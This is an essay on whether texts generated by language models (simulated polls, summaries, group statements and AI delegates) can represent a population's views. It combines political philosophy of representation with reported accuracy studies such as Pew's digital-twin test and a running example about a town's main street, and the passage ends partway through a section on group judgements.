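# When a language model speaks for a population: what could give its statements authority

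## What it means for a generated text to speak for people

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now produce texts that present what a group of people thinks or wants. Researchers run polls in which a model answers as every respondent. Governments are trying out models that summarize thousands of consultation letters in a few pages, and in some working systems a personal AI agent argues and votes in its owner's name. Such a text speaks for a population when somebody offers it, or takes it, as the view of the group and not only of whoever produced it. The question of whether anyone should speak for others is older than these models. Alcoff (1991), in *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, asked whether doing so is ever valid, particularly when the others are unlike the speaker or less privileged.

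Suppose a town of 1,000 adults has to decide what to do about cars on its main street. Four hundred want the street kept open to cars, 200 want it closed at weekends, and 400 want it fully closed. A newspaper can report that 40% of the adults want the street fully closed. A woman at a council hearing can say "we want the street closed". A recount would show whether the newspaper has described the townspeople correctly, but not whether the woman speaks for them, as she purports to.

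Townsend and Lupin (2021), in *Representation and Epistemic Violence*, use the example of a drug company to explain what changes when someone speaks for a group. When the company's official spokesperson says that "our vaccine" was 95% effective in a trial, the company has made the assertion, so it needs the evidence and has to answer challenges. Townsend and Lupin distinguish this from speaking about a group with an insider's knowledge and from speaking as a member who expresses the group's outlook, because neither of those commits anyone else. If "we want the street closed" spoke for the town in this sense, the 400 residents who want to keep driving down the street would also be party to the statement.

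Plain reporting can also mislead. In this town, 600 people want at least some closure and 600 want cars on weekdays, so "most residents want to restrict traffic" and "most residents want to keep weekday traffic" are both true. The share who want the street closed is 40% or 60%, depending on whether closing it only on weekends counts. Generated text often uses a bare plural instead, such as "residents want the street closed", which one reader takes as a loose statistic and another as the town's position.

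### How a model comes to write such a text

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe how language models are usually trained. A neural network learns from a vast amount of text to predict the next token, roughly the next word or piece of a word. Its developers then train it further, on examples and with rewards for good answers, until it can hold a conversation or summarise a document. Nobody in this process asks the residents of any particular town about their street, so anything specific to them has to be added afterwards by the operator, meaning the company, government or group that runs the system and publishes what it generates.

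Sometimes the operator adds nothing, as when someone asks a chatbot about pedestrian streets and it remarks that residents usually come to like them. The remark fits the articles and arguments in the training text, perhaps supplemented by a web search. For a town of 1,000, there is probably nothing to find about what residents think, but the chatbot's remark would be just as fluent.

A simulated poll is more deliberate. The operator describes a thousand people, called synthetic respondents, whose ages and jobs match the census, instructs the model to answer as each of them in turn, and counts the answers. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) built similar respondents at Google DeepMind for *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They drew age, gender, occupation and other traits from distributions that match the US population, and had a model write a life story for each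 simulated person. They used the results to develop their system before bringing in real participants, and they warn that they do not intend the simulations as accurate forecasts of human behaviour. The result of a simulated poll of the town might be "43% favour full closure", which looks exactly like a real poll result.

Summaries start from things people wrote. Lazar and Manuali give the example of the Recursive Public project, which built on a Taiwanese scheme for feeding public input into politics. Participants posted short statements about AI on a platform called Polis and voted on one another's. A language model then summarised the main arguments and grouped similar ones, and the exercise ended in a list of priorities. Lazar and Manuali point out that summarising, pushed to the limit, is already a decision procedure, since it turns a great many inputs into one output. From the town's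 letters, a model might write that residents "raised concerns about deliveries and trade, and many favoured some restriction". That is still a report, but its accuracy now depends heavily on how many residents "many" stands for.

A group statement is a single text, written as "we", that is meant to express what the members share. The best-known system for producing one is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. People write down their opinions, a model drafts candidate statements, and people criticise the drafts. Anthis and colleagues note that participants often preferred the results to statements by human mediators. The town's statement might be "We want a livelier main street and would support closing it to cars at weekends." Only 200 residents have that as their first choice. It may still be the statement that most residents could accept, but the first-choice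 figures do not show this.

When one text cannot cover everyone, an operator can publish a slate, a short list of statements meant to cover the different views in proportion to how many people hold them. Lazar and Manuali describe how Fish and colleagues did this using an approach called generative social choice. Fish's team collected participants' statements and opinions, then used GPT-4 to propose new statements and to predict how each participant would rate any statement, including ones the participant had never seen. A slate of five would fit the town, with two statements for keeping the street open, one for weekend closure and two for full closure, and each statement would cover 200 people.

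A personal AI delegate acts for one individual. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes giving every citizen an agent that reflects their opinions and ethical intuitions and votes on every bill. No country is governed this way, but *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website that does something similar for discussions. Each user's agent interviews the user and keeps a written memory. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It then writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate statements that the agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winner from all the rankings. The user may be unaware of this activity, but can later edit or withdraw what the agent submitted.

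This last feature distinguishes one person's delegate from a text for a whole group. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, observes that one can check a personal digital twin against the preferences its person expresses, whereas a collective twin has to bring different viewpoints together without erasing their differences. The owner of a delegate can look at its vote and say "that isn't what I think", but if all 1,000 people in the town look at their group statement, they will disagree about it. The problem is worse in a simulated poll, where, Low and colleagues argue, the people being simulated have no way to see, sanction or correct what the model produces about them.

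### Being reliable, being a spokesperson and having the last word

People who ask whether a generated text has "authority" tend to conflate several questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) usefully distinguishes theoretical from practical authority. A theoretical authority, such as a doctor giving a diagnosis, gives others a reason to believe something, while a practical authority gives them a reason to act. For example, when a legislature sets a speed limit of 55 mph, drivers acquire a duty not to exceed it.

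Evidential authority is theoretical authority on what the members of a group think. A text or speaker has it by being a reliable source on that subject. Decision authority is a kind of practical authority, the right to settle a matter in a way that binds the group. Representative standing is the status that makes a speaker's words count as the group's words in a given setting, and it is distinct from both kinds of authority. Philosophers disagree about where this standing comes from. Townsend and Lupin require the group to have authorised the speaker, among other conditions, while Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, holds that an audience can make someone an informal representative just by treating them as one.

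A pollster who has interviewed all 1,000 residents has strong evidential authority, and the council should believe her figures. She still cannot tell the council "we'll accept weekend closure if you build a car park", because nobody made her the town's negotiator. The two roles are easy to confuse, and Townsend and Lupin describe officials who confused them in a UN-funded forest programme in Nigeria. The organisers had to consult local communities, and they invited a few villagers whom they considered typical of rural people. A typical villager may be good evidence of what an average villager thinks, but the programme had to consult the communities as groups, and the communities had not appointed these people. The organisers treated the communities as having spoken when, in Townsend and Lupin's view, they had not.

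Standing can also exist without reliability. Suppose the town has a residents' association whose elected chair has not asked anyone about traffic in three years. When she tells the council that the association opposes closure, her statement counts as the association's position but is poor evidence of what its members think. Her standing also doesn't give her the power to decide, because only the council votes. Salkin makes a related distinction within representation. Someone whom only an audience has made a spokesperson can influence what that audience believes about the group, but needs the group's own authorisation to make concessions on its behalf. Decision authority can also exist on its own. A regional highways office might have the legal power to close the street even if it doesn't know what the residents think and doesn't claim to speak for them.

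*A Public Conception of Political Authority*, a chapter in political philosophy, gives a reason to question that last case. It argues that a political authority is legitimate only if it decides in the name of its citizens, so that they can regard the rules as theirs and bear responsibility for them. Its test case is the passage in Exodus where the Israelites promise Moses that they will keep God's laws, on the traditional reading before they know what the laws are. Although the laws are presumably just, the people have consented, and the procedure may have been perfectly equal, the chapter calls the arrangement tyrannical because the rules were made for the people and not in their name. If this is right, the highways office needs some kind of representative standing before it can rightfully close the street. Speaking in the town's name, however, does not give anyone the power to close it.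 The chapter also offers little support for the idea that copying people's opinions gives standing to speak for them, since it allows that faithful representation can produce decisions that citizens would not themselves have chosen.

The kind of authority a generated statement has depends on how it is used, so readers can't identify it from the words alone. "Resident 212 prefers weekend closure" is a prediction when a researcher generates it to test a model, but in Lavi's scheme the same output is a vote, and enough of these votes make a law.

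### Legitimacy and the belief in it

Legitimacy, as a moral standard, means having a right to authority and not merely holding it in practice. Another use of the word goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, for Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people who live under it believe in it, whether because of tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. Surveys can measure this belief. Suppose the council announces that an AI-generated statement will settle the matter of the street, and residents comply by parking elsewhere. The statement is effective, and residents may well believe in it, but it is still an open question whether the council had any right to hand the decision over. Conversely, a town can hold a fair vote and the losers can still be convinced that someone rigged it.

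Most existing measurements for AI systems are of people's beliefs. Anthis and colleagues had 746 people help draw up a budget for AI safety in three ways. They joined a discussion themselves, sent an agent that had interviewed them, and gave an interview to a single AI that then wrote the budget. People liked joining the discussion best. Sending an agent closed 82% of the gap in rated fairness between the single AI and joining the discussion, and 68% of the gap in satisfaction. These results are encouraging for using agents as delegates, but they are ratings of an experimental exercise. Even in the live discussion, the other four discussants were AI agents playing invented people. The ratings cannot show how a resident would feel if a budget made this way took away her parking space, let alone whether she ought to accept it.

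People's beliefs still matter to the moral question. The political theorist David Beetham argued that a power relationship is legitimate if it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. On that view, a useful survey would ask residents what makes a decision about their street fair, and someone would then have to check whether the process met their description.

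### The parts of a representation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* lists seven components that political representation has on almost any account. Here they are for the group statement above, "We want a livelier main street and would support closing it to cars at weekends", assuming the town office had a model write it from residents' letters and sent it to the council.

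| Component | In the town's statement |
|---|---|
| The representing party | The model, or the town office that set it up and published the result |
| The represented party | All 1,000 adults, or only those who sent letters |
| What it represents | Opinions about the street, and perhaps the interests behind them |
| The main activity | Drafting a common position |
| The setting | The council's consultation on the main street |
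| The audience | The councillors, and after them the press and the residents |
| What it leaves out | The wish of 400 people for no closure and of 400 for full closure; how strongly anyone feels; whoever did not write |

The first two rows each contain an "or", and problems tend to arise from those alternatives. A human spokesperson is one identifiable person. With a generated statement, it is unclear whether the representing party is the program or the office that chose the model and worded its instructions, and residents who object need to know whom to contact. It is equally unclear who is being represented. Salkin (2021), in *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, discusses people at a small town meeting who make decisions for everybody while believing that they speak only for themselves. In her view, they unknowingly represent their absent neighbours. The letter-writers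 are in the same position once the model turns their letters into a statement written as "we".

The list is unusual because it covers what a representation omits. That part draws on the political theorist Suzanne Dovi, who compares representation to a filter that makes some people and views present and others absent, and says that a judgement of its quality has to consider both. Dovi distinguishes between being physically missing from a process, being silent in it, and having a vote but not using it. Residents who never wrote in are missing. If a resident did write in, but the model dropped her point about wheelchair access, the councillors hear nothing from her. That case looks harder to detect, because the records show that she took part.

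### Pitkin's four tests

Modern discussion of representation starts from Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967). Pitkin took representing to mean making present again, and she found four views of it in ordinary usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a test for each view, and the town's statement does differently on each test.

On the formalistic view, what matters is whether people authorised the representative beforehand and can hold it accountable afterwards. The town office passes this test if the residents, directly or through a body they elected, gave it the job of speaking for them, and if they can punish it or make it respond. The test does not assess the quality of the statement, so an office with a proper mandate could pass even if it published nonsense.

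On the descriptive view, a representative should resemble the people it represents as accurately as possible. The weekend statement does poorly by that measure because it matches the first choice of only one resident in five. The slate of five statements does far better, and so would a bare table of the figures.

On the symbolic view, a statement speaks for people if they accept it, so the counts of 400, 200 and 400 aren't enough to tell how many people it speaks for. The statement might stand for nearly the whole town if the 400 on each side regard weekend closure as a decent compromise, but it stands for only 200 people if they regard it as a sell-out.

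On the substantive view, a representative acts for people and represents them well if the outcomes it advances serve their best interests. Some theorists infer those interests from the preferences people express. Others think people can be wrong about what is good for them. On their view, a statement that every resident likes could still represent them badly if the weekend closure it supports would put the town's only grocer out of business.

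Much of the engineering work on generated statements relies on a simpler idea, preference matching, which holds that a statement represents people to the degree that it reproduces their preferences. Jarrett and colleagues, whose 2025 paper Low and colleagues discuss, count an agent as a faithful representative of a person when it leads the group to the same outcome as the person would have. The idea is appealing because researchers can score a match. In Pitkin's terms, it combines the descriptive view with one reading of the substantive view, and leaves out authorisation, accountability and acceptance. Pitkin did not think resemblance was enough to explain representation, but she thought some quarrels about it would ease if people said which view they had in mind. That seems right here. A developer who reports a 95% match and a resident who complains that nobody asked her can both be correct,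 because they are applying different tests.

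## Matching the distribution of opinion

The simplest reason to treat a generated text as the town's own is that it reproduces what the townspeople think. Nobody has to appoint the speaker or approve the result. If 40% of the adults want the street kept open to cars, a simulated poll should give 40%, and the closer it comes, the better it represents them. This is preference matching, and anyone with a real survey can check it.

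### Putting a number on the match

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed a method for checking how well a model's answers match a population's opinions, which later researchers have kept using in various forms. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from surveys of US adults to nine language models. Before a model writes anything, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, including the letters that stand for the answers. Santurkar and colleagues read off the probabilities of those letters, left out the option of refusing to answer, and treated the rest like percentages in a poll.

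They then measured how far the model's spread of answers lay from the real one, using the Wasserstein distance. Imagine the respondents standing in groups along a line, one group per answer, with the answers in order. The distance is the least walking that turns the model's groups into the real ones, counted as the share of people who move times the number of steps they take. The representativeness score is then

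score = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

where W is the distance for a question and N is the number of answers it offers. Nobody can walk further than N − 1 steps, so the score runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the two distributions are identical.

The town's question has three answers in order: keep the street open, close it at weekends, or close it fully. The real split is 40/20/40. Suppose a model gives 10/80/10. To correct it, 30% of the people must move one step from the middle to the left and another 30% one step to the right, so W is 0.6 and the score is 1 − 0.6/2 = 0.7. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, both distributions have an average of 2, so anyone who compared only the averages would call this a perfect match, even though the model puts 80% of people on the compromise that only 20% chose.

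A score of 0.7 also sounds better than it is. The lowest possible score in this town is 0.5, which a model gets by putting all 1,000 people at one end. A model that put everyone down for weekend closure, which one resident in five wants, would get 0.6. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues scored groups of people on the same scale. Each of 60 demographic groups matched the US public better than any of the nine models did. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

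The score also doesn't measure whether the model attributes opinions to the right people. Suppose a model swaps the two camps, answering "close it fully" for each of the 400 residents who want cars and "keep it open" for each of the 400 who want full closure. The totals are still 40/20/40 and the score is a perfect 1, although the model is wrong about 800 people out of 1,000. This error would matter a great deal to a council that wanted to know what the shopkeepers think, though not to a newspaper that prints only the totals.

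The nine models are long obsolete, but one of the 2023 results recurs in newer work. The OpenAI models trained further on human feedback matched the public worse than those without that training. One of them, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, and gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. Its answers had converged on the most common views of liberals and moderates. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group helped a little, but they still matched some groups much better than others. Santurkar and colleagues also warned developers against just maximising the score, because a model that matched people perfectly would reproduce their prejudices.

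### Silicon sampling

Those scores mostly describe models that had no instructions about whom to imitate. In a simulated poll, researchers tell the model which person to imitate for each response. This method, often called silicon sampling, became popular after Argyle and colleagues tried it in 2023. They described thousands of real participants in a long-running US election survey to a model and asked it how each of them had voted. According to *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, a report by the polling firm Verasight, the model's answers matched people's actual votes 90% of the time.

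That figure is impressive and explains a lot of the enthusiasm, but the test was easy. A human guesser who knew a person's preferred party would do well at it, and the elections were already over, so the model's training data could have included accounts of them.

No residents take part in the town's simulated poll. One of its thousand profiles might be a 58-year-old woman who owns a shop and votes in local elections. The operator puts her profile into a prompt with the question about the street and its three possible answers, and the model picks one for her. If the profiles include too many shopkeepers, the operator gives each shopkeeper's answer less weight before adding up the answers, as an ordinary pollster would.

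### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center, the US polling organisation whose questions Santurkar and colleagues had used, published a much harder test in September 2026. Pew is not a neutral party, since it believes that measuring public opinion requires talking to the public, but it designed the test to give the simulation a good chance of succeeding. Its researchers used three waves of the American Trends Panel, Pew's standing panel of randomly selected US adults, and built a "digital twin" of each respondent they included. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) lists 6,700 people for the January 2026 survey, 3,398 for March and 4,981 for April. The main results come from twins running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

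The profiles held far more than a town office could know about its residents. They covered age, race, education, income, county, religious attendance and how the person had voted in 2022 and 2024. The researchers added 71 items from an earlier political survey of the same people, including their views on transgender athletes and on cuts to Social Security. They also had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 write an "expert reflection" on each profile, to draw out what a social scientist might infer from it. Each twin then took the survey one question at a time, in the same order and language as its human counterpart, with its own earlier answers in the prompt. The researchers then applied the usual survey weights.

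In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) reports an average error of 12 percentage points over nearly 300 questions, with errors above 15 points on about 28% of them. The error on a question is the average gap between the real and synthetic percentages for each answer. A 12-point error in the town could turn 40/20/40 into 58/20/22, and a council that had only the simulation would think a clear majority wanted to keep cars. That wrong result would score 0.82 on Santurkar and colleagues' scale.

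Errors were larger within groups. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports an average error of 12.4 points for all adults, 13.6 for Democrats, 15.1 for Black adults and 16.1 for Republicans. The overall figure is lower than either party's partly because errors about different people can cancel out. A simulation that seems accurate enough for the whole country can therefore be considerably less accurate for the people a politician most needs to hear about.

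The twins were also far too alike. Pew Research Center found that 98% of them said China gains more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42% of real adults. All of them said China had been getting stronger in recent years, compared with 62% of real people. The same thing happened on everyday questions. Asked how often they had trouble falling asleep, 77% of the twins answered "some days", compared with 36% of humans. On 47% of the questions, there was at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the three human surveys. A council that relied on such a poll could easily conclude that nobody held views that some of its residents do hold.

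The simulation also understated people's doubt. When an opinion question offered "not sure", people chose it 16% of the time and the twins 4%, even though the twins had been instructed that it was realistic not to know things. Pew Research Center also compared answers to 13 factual questions. People got about half of them right and the twins about 80%. Nearly all the twins (98%) correctly answered that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of the real respondents. When a twin didn't get a fact right, its answer was nearly always that it was unsure, and rarely a wrong answer. The simulation therefore left out people who are confidently mistaken, even though they also vote and write to the council.

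The twins also overstated the president's approval rating. Real approval of Donald Trump was 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, but approval among the twins was 46% both times. Pew Research Center traced the error to Republicans and people who lean Republican, whose real approval had dropped to 69% by April while their twins' approval stayed at 88%. The twins of Democrats were close to the real figures in both months. The error probably arose because a profile recorded that someone had voted for Trump in 2024 but contained nothing to show that she had since stopped approving of him.

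Stale training data doesn't explain all of the twins' errors. They did miss several recent developments, such as opinion on the war with Iran that began in February 2026. But more than 120 of Pew's questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and the model could have learned from those results. The average error on these questions was also 12 points, regardless of how much opinion had changed since the earlier surveys.

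### Another model, another public

Pew Research Center ran the January survey on both GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. The average errors were similar, at 13.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 11.4 for Opus, but the two simulated publics were very different, as Pew's figures show.

| Percentage who… | Real respondents | Opus 4.6 twins | GPT-5.1 twins |
|---|---|---|---|
| are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
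| see clear solutions to most big issues | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| want abortion legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| want abortion illegal in all cases | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| approve of Trump very strongly (his 2024 voters) | 65 | 46 | 88 |
| think Republicans in Congress have an obligation to support Trump's policies (Republicans) | 38 | 19 | 73 |

An operator using the GPT-5.1 results would describe Republicans as fervent loyalists, while one using the Opus results would describe them as rather lukewarm. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of a scale and Opus the middle, on almost any topic. Some of what looks like public opinion in these polls therefore comes from the model's tendency to favor certain parts of a scale.

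The models' accurate answers don't offer much guidance either. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which one or both models came within five points of the real result. They include retirement accounts, tariffs, police searches and whether people prefer big houses far apart to small ones close together. The researchers found no topic or type of question on which one model was reliably better. Without the human survey, nobody could have told which answers were accurate.

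### Why simulated people are too much alike

Pew tested Americans, using two commercial models that newer ones have since replaced. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, found the same narrowing in other countries and with other models. In their data, 1,991 adults in Chile, 843 in France and 434 in Brazil had chosen between pairs of policy proposals, 20 pairs each. They gave the same pairs to openly downloadable models, along with each person's age, sex and position on a left–right scale. They used the choices to place people on a kind of map, with similar preferences close together, and measured how spread out the people were. In the main comparisons, the variance among the simulated people was 0.4% to 10.5% of that among the real ones.

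Part of this was bound to happen, because a model that knows only three facts about each person and runs with the randomness turned off must give the same answer whenever the same facts and the same pair come up. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia acknowledge this, and also that their participants were online volunteers. But Pew's twins had dozens of facts each and still bunched together, so short profiles can't be the whole explanation.

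The simulated Chileans also did poorly at matching the individual people they represented. The best of 27 combinations of model and settings agreed with the real person 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. On a smaller set of choices held back for testing, always picking the generally more popular proposal was right 68% of the time, and none of the models that Fuentes-Jofre and Candia tried on those choices did better than 61%.

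Small changes to the prompt affected the models' choices more than they should. When the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals, between 12% and 31% of the choices changed. Adding a few words to one model's prompt to explain that the ends of the political scale meant extreme left and extreme right changed between 20% and 28% of its choices. In Chile, that model had divided left from right over the proposals roughly the wrong way round, and the added words raised the correlation with the real division from −0.44 to 0.41. But the simulated Chileans also became even more alike, so a prompt that makes the left-right division more accurate does not necessarily restore the variety of opinion.

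*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) gives the best account of what goes wrong within groups. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that most people don't hold tidy sets of opinions. Somebody may be conservative about taxes and liberal about the climate without having a theory that connects the two. The people that models simulate seem to be more consistent. Across three American surveys, their opinions on unrelated issues were between 1.6 and 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. A simulation of the town might therefore have every shopkeeper oppose closing the street and every cyclist support it, with hardly anyone like the real shopkeeper who cycles to work and can't decide.

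Newer models haven't obviously fixed this. Bang and colleagues queried OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol in October 2026, and it was the most extreme of their three models on all of these measures. The comparison is imperfect because they had it answer all of a person's questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

One remedy is to make the answers more random, which weakens the false correlations but makes the simulated people contradict themselves. With one model, the usual remedies reduced the consistency of a person's answers on a repeat of the survey to between 33% and 59% of the human level. Bang and colleagues did better by giving each simulated person some lasting quirks, such as a low interest in politics or a view on taxes to the left of their party. They also adjusted the totals to match published survey results. The simulated public became more lifelike, although its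 errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people. But the quirks were drawn at random and don't describe anyone in particular. The shopkeeper who cycles to work would now appear in the simulated town, but only by chance, and her views need not match those of any cycling shopkeeper who lives there.

### Calling the 2026 Senate races

All these tests compare a simulation with a survey, and surveys have problems of their own. An election gives an independent result, and a forecast made beforehand cannot draw on text about the outcome. Verasight set up such a test for 14 US Senate races in November 2026. It drew 1,000 profiles per state, matched to the 2024 election results and to a Pew benchmark for party loyalties, and used GPT-6 to estimate how each would vote. It then froze the forecasts five weeks before election day.

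The simulation's root-mean-square error on the margin between the two parties was 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the polling averages from the same day. This measure counts large misses more heavily than small ones. Both the simulation and the polls leaned too far towards the Republicans, by 5.7 and 3.8 points respectively. Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The simulation picked 9 of the 14 winners and the polls picked 10, so the results are more favourable to the simulation than the paper's title, which answers its own question with "No".

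*Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026) compared five organisations' final polls of human respondents in up to six toss-up Senate races. The average miss ranged from 2.1 points for the *New York Times* and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Those polls came later in the campaign than Verasight's forecasts and covered fewer races, so their errors aren't directly comparable with the simulation's. Still, "as good as a real poll" is a loose standard when the worst pollster's average miss is more than three times the best's.

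An election is also an imperfect test of opinion, because its result depends on who votes. Strength In Numbers (2026), a newsletter by one of the Verasight report's authors, attributes most of the polls' error to wrong assumptions about turnout. On that account, the pollsters reached a representative sample of the public but misjudged which people were likely to vote. A simulation could likewise reproduce the public's opinions accurately and still mispredict the election, or predict the election correctly despite getting those opinions wrong.

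Verasight's findings conflict with Pew's on the size of the differences between demographic groups. Pew's twins tended to exaggerate these differences. Verasight's simulated voters made them too small, though mostly in the right direction, with a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll. The two tests used different models and covered different topics, so it's hard to say which pattern is typical. Verasight's largest errors were among the young, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Profiles are least informative about these groups, which may also be the ones a campaign most wants to learn about.

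### The better way to ask

The strongest results in favour of simulation come from asking a model to estimate a group's distribution of answers, rather than to simulate individuals. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, asked a model what share of a group would choose each answer. They used 84 policy questions from a US survey of about 60,000 people, whom they divided into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For comparison, they had the model answer each question 20 times as a member of each group, as in silicon sampling. The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group.

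The improvement was large. Gong and colleagues used a version of Santurkar and colleagues' Wasserstein distance, and the direct estimates averaged 0.09, which corresponds to a representativeness score of roughly 0.91. Simulated individuals often gave the same answer all 20 times, so their group showed no disagreement, while the direct estimates made groups look slightly more divided than they were.

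The errors of the direct method were partly predictable, which may matter more in practice. Using only the wording of a question and the identity of the group, a statistical model could explain about half of the variation in the size of the error on questions it hadn't seen. An operator could use such predictions to spend the polling budget on the questions and groups where the method is likely to fail. When Gong and colleagues tried to predict errors for simulated individuals, the predictions were worse than having none.

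Gong and colleagues' findings call for caution because they tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The survey results had come out several months before the model's training data ended, so that data may have included summaries of them. The model was also less accurate about conservatives. But Pew's own researchers say that estimates for whole groups are generally more accurate than totals from twins. They chose twins to see exactly where a simulation goes wrong. So Pew's 12 points shouldn't be taken as the best a language model can do.

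Bang and colleagues mention two other approaches that help: training a model on survey answers, and building each simulated person from an interview with a real one. Both depend on collecting more information from people. They could make a survey cheaper or extend what it covers, but they don't remove the need to ask people questions.

### What accuracy would establish

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about three points, and a larger sample shrinks it. A million synthetic respondents would measure the model's answers very precisely, but the same 12-point gap between those answers and the public's would remain. The only way to learn the size of the gap is to ask some people. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia conclude that validation applies to a particular model with a particular prompt in a particular setting. An operator who switches to a newer model or rewrites the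 question has to check again.

If somebody did all this for the town and the simulation kept passing, it would have evidential authority about the totals. The council could rely on it much as it relies on a pollster, and a town that can't afford a pollster would be better informed. There seems to be no reason in principle why better models couldn't reach this standard. The council would need a separate check on shopkeepers before relying on the simulation for their views. Accurate totals wouldn't help it find out one named resident's answer, as the example of the swapped camps shows.

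Even a perfect score would not settle what the town's statement should say, because a 40/20/40 split supports both a sentence about restricting traffic and one about keeping it on weekdays. Somebody has to choose which one to send to the council, and the distribution doesn't give the model or the town office the right to choose for the residents.

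## Why matching opinions is not yet representing people

Suppose the town office had a simulation that always gave the right totals on the main street and the right answer for every named resident. Political theorists and philosophers have several reasons to doubt the preference-matching view that the office would then represent the town about as well as anyone could.

### Pitkin's map

In 1789 Mirabeau told the Estates of Provence that a representative body should be to the nation what a scale map is to its land. Supporters of proportional representation later took up the comparison, and Hanna Pitkin used it against them. Even a perfect map only gives people information about the land and doesn't act for it. By the same reasoning, an assembly that represents people only by resembling them is a source of information about what they think. Nobody needs to authorise it, just as nobody needs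 to authorise a map for it to be accurate. It also has nothing to account for, because it hasn't acted on anyone's behalf. Pitkin thought this was why admirers of such assemblies so often say that an assembly's job is to talk rather than govern.

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, applies her argument to AI projects in *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, an essay in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. His main example is a 2023 call for proposals in which OpenAI asked teams to design a "democratic process" where a broadly representative group would discuss how AI should behave, including whose outlook a chatbot should reflect by default. The results would not bind OpenAI, at least at first. Farrell points out that the public hasn't delegated anything to such a group, and that the group doesn't report back to the public. By the time anyone hears its conclusions and wants to complain,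 it has probably dispersed. He also thinks these exercises tend to cover questions that AI companies find a nuisance and avoid the ones their profits depend on, such as who decides when to release a new model.

Farrell attributes this mainly to how software engineers think, rather than to cynicism. They work every day with compressed copies that lose some detail but keep what matters, so a small group that stands in for a whole country looks to them like a familiar kind of problem, and one they can make progress on. But that progress only makes the copy more accurate. His complaint seems to apply even more strongly to a simulated poll, which has no members who could report back to anyone.

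Even a simulation that gets every answer right is right only about the questions it was asked. If an office planning changes to a street asks about cars and never about benches, the answers won't cover the needs of residents who can't walk the length of the street without a rest. The philosopher Iris Marion Young made a similar point about human representatives, whose resemblance to a group in one respect can hide the differences within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives her example of a Latino representative who might, without meaning to, represent straight Latinos at the expense of gay and lesbian ones.

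The political scientist Jane Mansbridge offers the best answer to Pitkin. Mansbridge describes voters who choose a representative because she already wants what they want. They don't have to watch her closely or threaten to remove her, since she would do much the same anyway. Of the four forms of representation that Mansbridge finds in modern democracies, three don't rely on formal authorisation and accountability. A perfectly matched model looks like the ideal case of an agent who already agrees with you, so perhaps matching people's opinions is closer to representing them than Pitkin allowed.

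I don't think the answer quite works, because Mansbridge's voters still choose their representative, who still owes them an explanation of what she does. *The Democratic Ontology Deficit* (2026) argues that a language model can't take on this relationship with voters. Training on text lets a model reproduce the style of official speech without the position, the obligations, and the public to answer to that make such speech official. A model can write "we have listened carefully to residents" even when nobody has a duty to listen. The town office could take on that duty and use the simulation to carry it out, but then the office's standing would come from the duty and from whoever imposed it.

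### A group without a single view

The main street case is easier than it looks because it involves only one question, and the answers have a natural order. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) discusses the median rule, which orders people by their answers and picks the middle person's answer. In the town, that is weekend closure, the only option that a majority think doesn't go too far and a majority think goes far enough, with 600 people in each case. So here the distribution does point to an answer.

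Problems arise when a statement gives reasons. Suppose the town is also considering a swimming pool, and everyone agrees that the town should build one only if it needs one and can afford it. Residents' opinions split evenly three ways.

| | The town needs a pool (P) | The town can afford a pool (Q) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of residents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One third | Yes | No | No |
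| One third | No | Yes | No |
| Total in favour | Two thirds | Two thirds | One third |

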